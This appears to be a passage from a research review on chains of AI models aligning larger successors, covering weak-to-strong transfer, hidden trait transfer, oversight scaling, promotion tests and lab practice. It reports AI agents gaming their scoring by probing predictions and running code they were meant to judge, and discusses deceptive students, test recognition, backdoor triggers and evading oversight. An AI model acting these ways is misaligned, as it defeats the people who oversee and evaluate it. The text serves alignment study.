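By the paper's definition, the student knows this answer because a copy trained on correct labels was nearly certain of it. But the student trained by GPT-2 was almost undecided, and a small push towards helpfulness changed its choice. A student's judgements are probably weakest where its teacher's labels were wrong or unsure, so failures would be concentrated there even if the student had learned nothing about its teacher's limits.

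The attempted remedies fit this explanation too. Yang and colleagues removed every label that was wrong or on which the teacher was less than 75% sure, but this didn't reliably lower the scores. They suggest the student may infer what the teacher doesn't know from which cases are missing. The student may also have had no training on the removed cases, which would leave its judgements on them just as easy to change. Giving uncertain labels less weight also had little effect.

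Yang and colleagues are more cautious about students trained without any conflict. These students also made mistakes on cases that only they should have known, and stronger students made more of them. The researchers say they can't fully separate active deception from the effect of the teacher's wrong labels. They also ran each experiment only once because of the cost, although the general pattern was the same across four thresholds for counting an answer as known.

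"Hidden failure" would be a better name than "deception" for what the experiments measured. Whatever the cause, if M2 loses harmlessness mostly in cases that M1 can't judge, M1 will miss most of the damage when it checks M2.

### Harmlessness through an intermediate model

The same paper tested whether a chain reduces these hidden failures. Mistral 7B was always the final student, and the researchers tried every model between it and the first teacher as the intermediate one:

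1. The first teacher learned from correct labels, then labelled a second set of pairs.
2. The intermediate model learned from those labels, then labelled the original set.
3. Mistral 7B learned from the intermediate model's labels and from the conflicting helpfulness data.

Deception scores were lower with an intermediate model than with direct transfer, and the final student was also more accurate. This is likely because the intermediate model had learned some cases that the first teacher hadn't, so it labeled them better. But deception scores were still well above zero, and Yang and colleagues describe the effect as limited.

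This experiment provides the most direct evidence that smaller steps can help with something close to a value. But it was easier than a real chain, because the helpfulness data appeared only at the last step, so the intermediate model learned harmlessness without a conflicting goal. In practice, every model in the chain would also need to be helpful. If the conflict between the two goals damaged an intermediate model's judgement, its labels could pass the damage on.

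A stricter version would introduce the conflict at every step and compare the final student with one trained directly by the first teacher. It would also count failures that the intermediate model can't recognise, because people would rely on that model to check the next one. The deception scores in this experiment used only the knowledge of the first teacher and the final student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

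So far, the teacher's labels have been about the value it was meant to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on traits through data that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats.
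2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers.
3. A student with the same base model learns from the lists, without seeing the instruction.
4. Researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student often names the teacher's favourite animal, both with several OpenAI models and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that a student can acquire not only harmless preferences like this but also misaligned behaviour from data that contains no misaligned text. Reading the training data would therefore not reveal the problem.

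Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher having nearly the same starting parameters. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, where its output on numbers is a + b and its fondness for owls is b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Developers raise the teacher's b to 1, which makes it fond of owls and also changes its output on numbers to 1. The student then trains to match that output, and gradient descent raises its a and b equally until each is 0.5. The student is now half as fond of owls as its teacher, although it trained only on numbers. If the output on numbers and the fondness for owls depended on separate parameters, the same training would not change the student's fondness for owls.

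The general proof covers a single small training step from a shared starting point, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a real model. The results vary a lot with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small addition to it, the smallest addition raised the rate to 87%.

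Nief and colleagues found the strongest effect with medium-sized LoRA additions and none with full fine-tuning, and concluded that LoRA causes the effect. Lawrence Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they chose the best learning rate for each size, the effect fell steadily as the additions grew. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but needed far more data. Penalties that limit how much the student changes made the transfer stronger, so keeping a student close to its starting point doesn't protect it from hidden traits.

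The two papers also show that a test can easily miss an inherited trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named the wolf about 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but only 13% of the time without it. Lawrence Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still put the teacher's animal into ordinary stories. Tests should therefore use several contexts and include tasks that don't mention the trait. They should also cover traits close to the intended one, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show these too.

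### Hidden traits in a chain of different sizes

If hidden traits pass only between models with a shared starting point, they can't pass from M1 to M2, which have different numbers of parameters and come from separate pretraining runs. This would benefit a chain, because an unnoticed quirk in M1 couldn't reach M2 through labels about something else. But a good trait would also pass on only if the labels express it, so developers couldn't count on M2 absorbing M1's general character from ordinary tasks.

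Two ways of building a chain would weaken this protection. When a model teaches a fresh copy of its own base model, as in the repeated rounds at one size, teacher and student start with the same parameters. Developers also sometimes build a student's starting parameters from its teacher's, which could have a similar effect.

Later work on models with different starting points has given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences passed between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, with each serving as teacher in turn. After training, students named the teacher's animal about as often as before, or less often. For example, a Qwen student taught by a dog-loving OLMo model chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

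*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a skill. A Qwen teacher with 97.6% accuracy at counting letters answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model improved by 16.8 percentage points at letter counting after training on these answers, while a control student trained on the untrained model's answers did not improve. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

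Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, including models of different sizes. They first trained students on number lists from a teacher that preferred a particular animal. For every student, they also trained a control on lists from a model without the preference, and they counted how many students had a stronger preference than the highest-scoring control. Among Pythia students with the same base model as their teacher, 97% exceeded that control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. Between Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, 18% exceeded it, with a median increase of only 1.9 points. Chance would produce far fewer such students, so the effect is real, but it is usually tiny. The strongest cases often followed long training that also made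 the students worse at ordinary text.

On-policy distillation passed on preferences more consistently and with less training when the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, not only for the one the student picked. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is the small-to-large direction that staged alignment requires. It acquired little from the larger models.

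But much of this transfer may not have been hidden. The student's training text never mentioned bears, but the student could still learn that the teacher gave "bear" a higher probability than usual. Tang and colleagues tested this with a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. When they removed animal names from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

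Lawrence Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. Filters removed the answers that mentioned the preference, but models from other families still picked it up when trained on the rest. People and language models could find traces of it in the remaining text. Traits therefore seem to pass between different models mostly through the meaning of the text, although copies of one model can also pass them on through patterns that nobody can read.

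For a chain of increasingly large models, this makes careful filtering more useful than the original results suggested, though filtering is still hard. Developers can remove mentions of bears using a short list of names, but no such list exists for a tendency to flatter or to hide mistakes. A teacher that scores every token of its student's answers has many chances to pass on such a tendency. For the same reason, on-policy distillation might pass on more of a teacher's honesty than labels do, though Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours.

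They also found that a teacher's behaviour doesn't fully predict what its student will learn. They gave teachers the bear preference by training them on documents about how much people love bears. Teachers trained on first-person statements had a stronger preference than those trained on third-person ones, but passed on less of it. Placing the statements at the start of each document instead of the end also reduced the transfer, although the teachers' preference was about as strong. If values work the same way, two versions of M1 could pass the same tests and still produce very different students.

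Each of these experiments on hidden traits covers only one handover from teacher to student. Among the safety studies here, only *Super(ficial)-alignment* tests a chain, and that chain has two steps, so none of the studies shows whether a value would fade, hold steady or grow over many steps. Tang and colleagues' method would suit a first test, because it already includes controls and models of several sizes. The 160-million-parameter model could pass its preference to the 410-million-parameter model, which would then teach the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For comparison, a second copy of the largest model would learn directly from the smallest, and a third would learn through a chain that started without the preference.

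## Deciding whether a student may teach the next model

Before M2 labels any data for M3, developers have to decide whether M2 is fit to teach. The checks they use make up a promotion test. If the test misses a fault in M2, the fault enters M3's training data, and M3's labels may then carry it to every later model.

Suppose one student in six has a serious fault, and the test catches nine out of ten faulty students. Out of 60 students, 50 sound ones and one faulty one pass, so about 2% of the promoted students are faulty. If the steps are independent, the chance that a chain of ten promotions contains no faulty teacher is 0.98^10, or 82%. After 34 promotions, it falls to about 50%. To reach 99% over ten steps, each promotion would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

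This may be too pessimistic, because a student can correct some of its teacher's errors. It may also be too optimistic if M2 helps both train and test M3, because a single fault in M2 then damages M3's labels and makes the damage harder to find.

### The theory of nested oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, and if this works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat each step as a contest in which the stronger model tries to get something past its overseer.

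The contestants have Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model has separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, because these are different skills, and a general rating for overall ability. In the theory, a model too weak for a task gains nothing at it from a little more general ability. Above some level, its task rating rises linearly with its general rating, and eventually it levels off because there is nothing more to gain. The slope of the rising part is the number of task points gained per general point.

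Every step has to succeed, so the chance for a chain of n steps is the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the final model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it at the task, and both slopes are 1. A model with the same general ability as the first overseer would then be 200 points worse at evading than the overseer is at overseeing. The overseer has this 200-point advantage at every step, so with two steps, each opponent is 250 points ahead in general ability but only 50 points ahead at the task.

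| Steps | General gap per step | Opponent's lead at the task | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Smaller steps are easier, but with a head start of 200 points, the chance of success at each step cannot exceed 76%, however small the gap becomes. Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

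Many steps help when the overseer has a large head start. If the general gap is 1,500 points and the task gap is 500, the head start is 1,000 points. A single step would then succeed about 5% of the time, compared with about 93% for nine steps. For very large head starts, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps is the general gap times ln 10 divided by 400, or about one step for every 174 points of the general gap.

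If the overseer has no head start, one step is best. Its chance of success is then below 50% at every step, and adding steps lowers the overall chance even though each step gets easier.

If general ability improves overseeing more than evading, later overseers have a larger advantage, so longer chains become worthwhile as the total gap grows. If it improves evading more, the overseers' advantage shrinks along the chain and eventually disappears. In one task that Engels and colleagues tested, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps, but one step was best for the largest.

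### Estimates for four tasks

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings of up to 14 language models in four contests, then used the theory to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Stop a role-played escape | 9.4% |
| Find sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Find the hidden opponent in a group game | 13.5% |
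| Judge a debate | 51.7% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the much better figure for debate overstates its advantage over the others. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

None of these figures is a forecast for a real chain. The general ratings of all the models in the experiments span only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and calculated the results of longer chains from them, assuming that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors build up or partly cancel out. The opponents were also ordinary models prompted to act against the overseer, and a model trained to evade oversight might be much better at it.

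Teaching a model also differs from catching it, because a teacher has to produce a student that behaves well, while an overseer wins a contest by stopping its opponent. Engels and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same method to rate how well models train a stronger model on weak labels, but they leave this for later work. For a promotion decision, the useful part of the theory is the head start, which developers can test by checking whether a teacher reliably finds faults in models of its own general ability. If it doesn't, adding more steps is unlikely to help.

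### Questions with known answers

The simplest promotion test is a set of questions that people can answer with confidence and that the student hasn't seen in training. The test is easy to repeat, and developers can compare different students' scores directly. Some of the questions should be requests that the student has to act on.

A student that scores well may still teach badly, as Bao and colleagues' mathematics chains showed. A promotion test could therefore include a trial lesson, in which the student labels a small dataset, developers train an inexpensive model on the labels, and people test that model.

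Known answers are hardest to find for the difficult questions that matter most. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses tests for the more demanding decision of whether to let AI systems align their successors with almost no human involvement. One suggestion is to use research that experts have completed but never published. A model can't have memorised the results, and the experts can compare its work with their own.

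Redwood Research also suggests making the supervision worse on purpose. In a chain, developers could train one copy of M3 on M2's labels for all cases and another on M2's labels for easy cases only, then compare the two on hard cases that people can still judge. If the second copy behaves much worse, M3 probably won't behave well on questions that are too hard for M2. Redwood Research expects such tests to help improve a method but not to provide a high level of assurance.

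### Human audits

People can also audit the student by reading a random sample of its judgements. An audit can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, if the auditors recognise them, but it works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of judgements, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 0.1%, the same sample has only a 26% chance, and auditors would need about 3,000 judgements to reach 95%.

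Auditors are more likely to catch a student's mistakes if they add cases where the student disagrees with its teacher or is unsure. They still need cases chosen purely at random, because the added cases will never include those where the student confidently repeats its teacher's mistake.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives three reasons to expect audits to get weaker over time: people's capacity for review is unlikely to keep up with the amount of work AI systems produce, companies have an economic incentive to review less, and growing trust in AI leads to less scrutiny. All three apply to a chain that has gone well for several steps. Developers could guard against weaker audits by fixing the size of each audit before the chain starts.

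### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment tests whether a supervisor can get reliable work from a model that knows more than the supervisor does. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a subject that the model knows better than ordinary people but not as well as experts.
2. Non-experts try to make the model reliable, using any method that doesn't involve the experts' help.
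3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts evaluate the result. They compare the model with one trained under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again.

In a promotion test, M2 can take the place of the non-experts, while people who know the subject act as the experts. The experts withhold their answers until M2 has finished training M3, then compare M3 with a copy of the same base model trained on those answers. Burns and colleagues' three-model experiment has much the same structure. A full sandwiching experiment also tests whether the supervisor can tell when its method has worked, which a promotion decision requires.

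Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. The researchers didn't train the model further, and they used existing answer keys instead of experts.

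| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, which suggests that a supervisor can get good answers from an unreliable model with more knowledge than the supervisor has. But the people were overconfident. When four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story questions. A promotion test that relied on the supervisor's confidence would let many mistakes through.

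The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question. Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one per task who had done better alone than the model did.

In a later experiment with less encouraging results, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) gave 192 people four questions each on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model answered exactly 75% correctly. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

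Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 exam results and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the others. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

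In the new experiment, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They were better at resisting its wrong answers but did not clearly do better overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

When M2 reviews M3, developers should therefore check whether relying on M2's verdicts is more accurate than accepting all of M3's answers. If it isn't, M2's approval adds nothing. Developers can use sandwiching to check this only on subjects where some people still outperform M3. For larger models, they would have to rely on how well the method worked on smaller ones.

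### Earlier teachers and direct copies

M2 is the most capable reviewer for M3 among the models that have already passed. But people have examined M1 most closely, and if developers have kept it unchanged, a fault that first appeared in M2 can't have affected it.

The 500-point example gives a rough idea of what M1, the first overseer, could add. The halfway model catches the final model 42.9% of the time, and M1 catches it 15.1% of the time. If their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 51% of the time. The gain is useful but small, and it would shrink in a longer chain as M1 fell further behind.

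An earlier teacher shouldn't have a veto, because M3 may have corrected one of its mistakes. It is better for people to review the cases where the two disagree. Comparing their answers won't reveal failures in cases that no teacher understands, like those counted in Yang and colleagues' deception score.

Developers can also train a fresh copy of M3's base model directly on M1's labels and compare it with the M3 that learned from M2. The direct copy can't have learned mistakes that began in M2. If it refuses a harmful request and the other version helps, developers should look for the cause in M2's labels. In the mathematics chains the direct copy was also slightly more accurate, so developers may want to train it anyway. The main drawback is an extra training run at every step. Developers can't use the comparison to find mistakes that came from M1 or M3's base model, because both versions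 share them.

### Why several checks can miss the same fault

Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults, because the second check then catches nothing the first missed.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this problem affects alignment methods. They listed seven methods and seven conditions that could make a method fail, then judged which methods each condition would affect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization had five weaknesses in common:

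- AI capabilities reach an extreme level or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models start to deceive their trainers early in training.
- Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways.

The two methods that rely on feedback from AI models could also fail if the models collude. Dung and Mai say the methods' weaknesses overlap because developers use all three to adjust a model that has already gained most of its abilities from pretraining. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it covers training methods rather than promotion tests. Still, a promotion test made up of a reward model, an AI judge and a review by the previous teacher would probably have many of the same weaknesses.

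Shared training data can also make checks fail together. If M1, M2 and M3 were all trained on web pages containing the same false medical claim, M3 may repeat the claim and both teachers may approve it. Their agreement would look like three pieces of evidence but come from one source. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can share pretraining data, later training methods and blind spots.

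There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so more often when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. This is a problem for a chain, because its reviewers' errors would become more alike as people had to rely on them more.

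Using a judge from another developer may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. This doesn't fit well with the 2025 finding about developers, possibly because the 2026 study measured judgements of which answer people prefer, while the earlier result came from multiple-choice questions. A promotion test is closer to the 2026 setting. The 2026 study proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors tend to coincide, though developers would need some cases with trusted answers to identify those judges.

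Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising than adding judges. In Dung and Mai's analysis, debate and representation engineering (finding concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activations and adjusting them) share only one weakness, dangerous generalization. In a test that combined human audits, debates and inspection of the student's activations, the three methods would therefore be less likely to all miss the same fault. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly recommends varied sources of evidence and a clear separation of authority between supervising models.

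People should also decide which parts of the test the chain's own models may help build. If M2 writes M3's test questions and the program that marks them, a fault in M2 can affect M3's training, the test and the result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this a circular dependence, because the oversight becomes something a faulty system could attack. At least one part of every promotion test should therefore come from people and be inaccessible to the models.

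### Students that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that a student behaves the same way when teaching as when tested. Dung and Mai cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) as tentative evidence that a capable model may pretend to share its trainers' goals. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on models that behaved badly only when the prompt contained a trigger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training on adversarial prompts did not remove this behaviour.

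The experiment shows that a model can pass every test that leaves out the trigger. It doesn't show that models develop triggered behaviour by themselves, because the researchers planted the trigger. If a student could recognise tests, any sign that it was no longer being tested could serve as the trigger.

Redwood Research mostly sets this problem aside and assumes that developers solve it by other means. It warns that a model may easily recognise a test, especially one that tempts it to misbehave. One of its suggestions is to mislead the model about some aspect of the test, if necessary by building an entire fake world, and see whether its behaviour changes.

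A chain may have a small advantage here because a teacher's work is repetitive. If M3's job is to compare pairs of answers, developers can hide pairs where they already know which answer is better among thousands of ordinary ones in the same format. They can keep doing this after M3 has passed, so there is no obvious switch from testing to real work. The method is less useful in subjects where M3 could tell which pairs people are able to judge, because developers can only plant those pairs.

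### What to do after a failed test

When M3 fails, developers should stop using its labels, including any that M4 has already learned from. They then need to find out where the fault began:

1. Run the failed cases on M2 and M1.
2. If M2 fails them too, look for the fault in M2 and its labels. M2's own promotion was probably a mistake, and developers should recheck any other model it taught.
3. If M2 passes, examine the step itself. The gap may have been too large, the training may have gone on too long, or M3's base model may have had a tendency that M2's labels didn't correct.
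4. Fix the cause, then train a fresh copy of M3's base model. Training the failed student on the cases it got wrong may only teach it to pass the test.
5. Test the new student on different cases.

Repeating the training until a student passes is dangerous. Suppose the fault comes from M2, so that every student it teaches is faulty, and the test catches 90% of them. After seven independent attempts, there is a 52% chance that at least one faulty student has passed. Developers should therefore set a limit on attempts in advance and count earlier failures as evidence against a student that passes later.

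The same problem arises when developers try different training methods and keep the one with the best test results. Redwood Research suggests improving the method with one set of tests, then checking it with another set different enough to reveal whether the method only suits the first. A poor result on the second set doesn't solve the problem, so developers still need a method they have some reason to expect will work.

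If the fault remains, developers can try a smaller step or have people label the kind of case that M3 gets wrong. They can also end the chain at M2 and keep using it for work within its abilities. Ending the chain will be unpopular if a competitor is about to release a larger model. Redwood Research expects thorough testing to be very difficult with only a few months and much easier with a few years. Developers should therefore agree on what counts as a failure and who can stop the chain before they train M2.

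## How laboratories use earlier models to train later ones

There is no known published case of a laboratory building a full chain in which each larger model got its alignment mainly from a smaller one. Laboratories do use existing models to judge answers, write training data and look for faults in newer models, so parts of the proposal are already common practice. But these existing models are usually at least as capable as the ones they help train.

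### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers wrote 16 principles instead. One of them asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They chose the principles fairly informally and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them for real use. The method works as follows:

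1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It criticises each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and does this four times.
2. Developers fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate base model reads a principle and both answers, and judges which is less harmful.
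4. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

The judge's labels are probabilities. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the label for A is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. These labels worked much better than definite verdicts. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 every time, so the researchers kept the labels in that case between 0.4 and 0.6. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

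Bai and colleagues trained assistants with 52 billion parameters in their main runs, and the labels they checked for calibration came from a separate model of the same size, not a smaller teacher. Larger models were better judges on 438 test comparisons, and the trend suggested that base models would need more than 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on human labels.

People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, while the judge model supplied 182,831 on harmlessness. In human ratings, the resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than one trained on human labels for both. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

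In Constitutional AI, the values come from a short text that anyone can read, and the judge only has to apply it. In a chain, M3 gets its values from M2's judgements, without such a text unless developers add one. Bai and colleagues also thought that AI supervision could keep up with more powerful systems if the supervisor's abilities grew in proportion and it stayed aligned. The teacher in a chain is always the weaker model, so the method has to work without the first condition.

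### Nvidia's iterative alignment

The nearest published process to a chain comes from the chip company Nvidia. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an "iterative weak-to-strong alignment" inspired by Burns and colleagues:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller model that another company had already aligned, wrote conversations and answers.
2. Nvidia trained an unfinished version of its 340-billion-parameter base model on this data. The resulting assistant outperformed Mixtral.
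3. That assistant wrote better data, which Nvidia used to train a later version of the base model.

Mixtral was the only teacher smaller than its student. After that, teacher and student were the same size, and the student was stronger because its base model had had more pretraining. Nvidia's account doesn't compare the result with a final model trained directly on Mixtral's data, so we can't tell what the intermediate assistant added.

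These teachers also mostly wrote answers, while a reward model judged them. Nvidia built the reward model on the full-size base model and trained it on 10,000 human-labelled examples. It rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Nvidia used the ratings to discard poor conversations and rank competing answers. In early rounds, Nvidia had used an ordinary language model to compare answers, but on pairs that were hard to tell apart it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 87% for the reward model.

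In Nvidia's process, models wrote more than 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training, and people labelled only about 20,000 examples. Half of those examples trained the model that judged much of the rest, so people contributed more than their share of the data would indicate. The process is good evidence that a weaker model can write useful training data for a stronger one. It is much weaker evidence that a smaller model can pass on its values, because a full-size judge trained on human labels selected what the student learned.

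### Large models training smaller ones

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "strong-to-weak distillation" for ordinary distillation from a powerful, well-aligned model. Companies often use this method to produce the smaller models in a family.

Alibaba used two large models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, to train six smaller ones, the smallest with 0.6 billion. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller models first learned from answers the larger ones had written, then went through on-policy distillation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for models that also process images. Alibaba also used an early version of the largest of these models to screen questions. It answered each question 16 times, and the developers set a rule to drop any it never got right.

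Using a large model to train smaller ones makes sense for a company that needs the large model anyway. But it can't help with the problem staged alignment is meant to solve, because someone has to align the largest model first.

### The cost argument for starting small

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and developers normally repeat it for every model in a family. Bao and colleagues argue that developers could spread this cost by training a small expert once and using it to teach all the larger models, which would contribute knowledge the expert lacks.

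Training times from Feng and colleagues' mathematics experiments suggest how much computing time a small teacher could save. If their small expert also used 32 processors, training it and teaching one 7-billion-parameter student would take 5,152 processor-hours. With three students, the total would be 5,216, compared with 30,720 for running reinforcement learning on each student separately.

Using a smaller teacher to save resources can produce a worse student. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, students of all five sizes scored within half a point of direct reinforcement learning when the teacher was the same size, but larger students trained with the smallest teacher scored well below it.

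The argument also supports direct transfer over a chain of teachers. If one expert can teach models of every size, intermediate teachers only add training runs. A chain would save money only if its final student were good enough to skip other training that a directly taught student would still need.

For alignment, this approach would also save human labour, because people would label examples for one small model instead of a whole family. Every student would still need its own promotion test, because a small expert's passing results are little evidence of what a much larger student will do.

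### Small judges and trial models

There is some evidence that a judge can be smaller than the model it trains. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model graded a 4-billion-parameter student's answers to science questions. The student ended up scoring higher than one trained by an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its assessments.

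Probes built on larger models had a different problem. They gave too many answers nearly the same high score. The training method compares several answers to each question, so scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 provide almost no information about which answer is better. A judge therefore has to distinguish between the answers its student actually writes, and a larger judge won't necessarily do this better. But GPT-4o, a much more capable model, marked the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a small judge can replace a strong one. The experiment was also research on science questions and didn't test values.

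Developers also use small models to plan the training of large ones. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes trials on a 4-billion-parameter model before the training of a 120-billion-parameter model. The developers chose which lessons to apply to the large model, and the small model didn't teach it directly. One trial added computer-generated examples meant to preserve existing skills, and the small model's score for following instructions rose from 86.1% to 88.2%, close to the 88.7% it had before the new training. The developers decided that the remaining gap called for more data of other kinds, and the large model then improved on its own starting score. The developers changed several settings between trials, so the results don't isolate the effect of each change.

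### Claude agents working on weak-to-strong training

An existing model can also help by doing alignment research, as OpenAI's superalignment plan proposed. Anthropic's April 2026 post *Automated Alignment Researchers* notes that frontier models already contribute to developing their successors.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents research weak-to-strong training. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The main task for teacher and student was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a remote program returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each attempt.

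Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the teacher's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 40% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses A. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on questions like this, whichever answer is better, the new probability of A is:

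(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.61

The student trains on this value. The method then updates the labels using the trained student's outputs and repeats the training. It estimates the teacher's reliability without correct answers, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the teacher and student agree. For training on values, it has the same weakness as the confidence loss.

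The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and used the test scores to guide their search. They also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

The gains held up only partly on new tasks. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both. The other relied on guesses by the untrained student. It worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where those guesses were much less accurate.

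Wen and colleagues used the method in the example above at production scale to train Claude Sonnet 4.0 on preferences about helpfulness. The score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. The base model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for these preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a direct choice between A and B.

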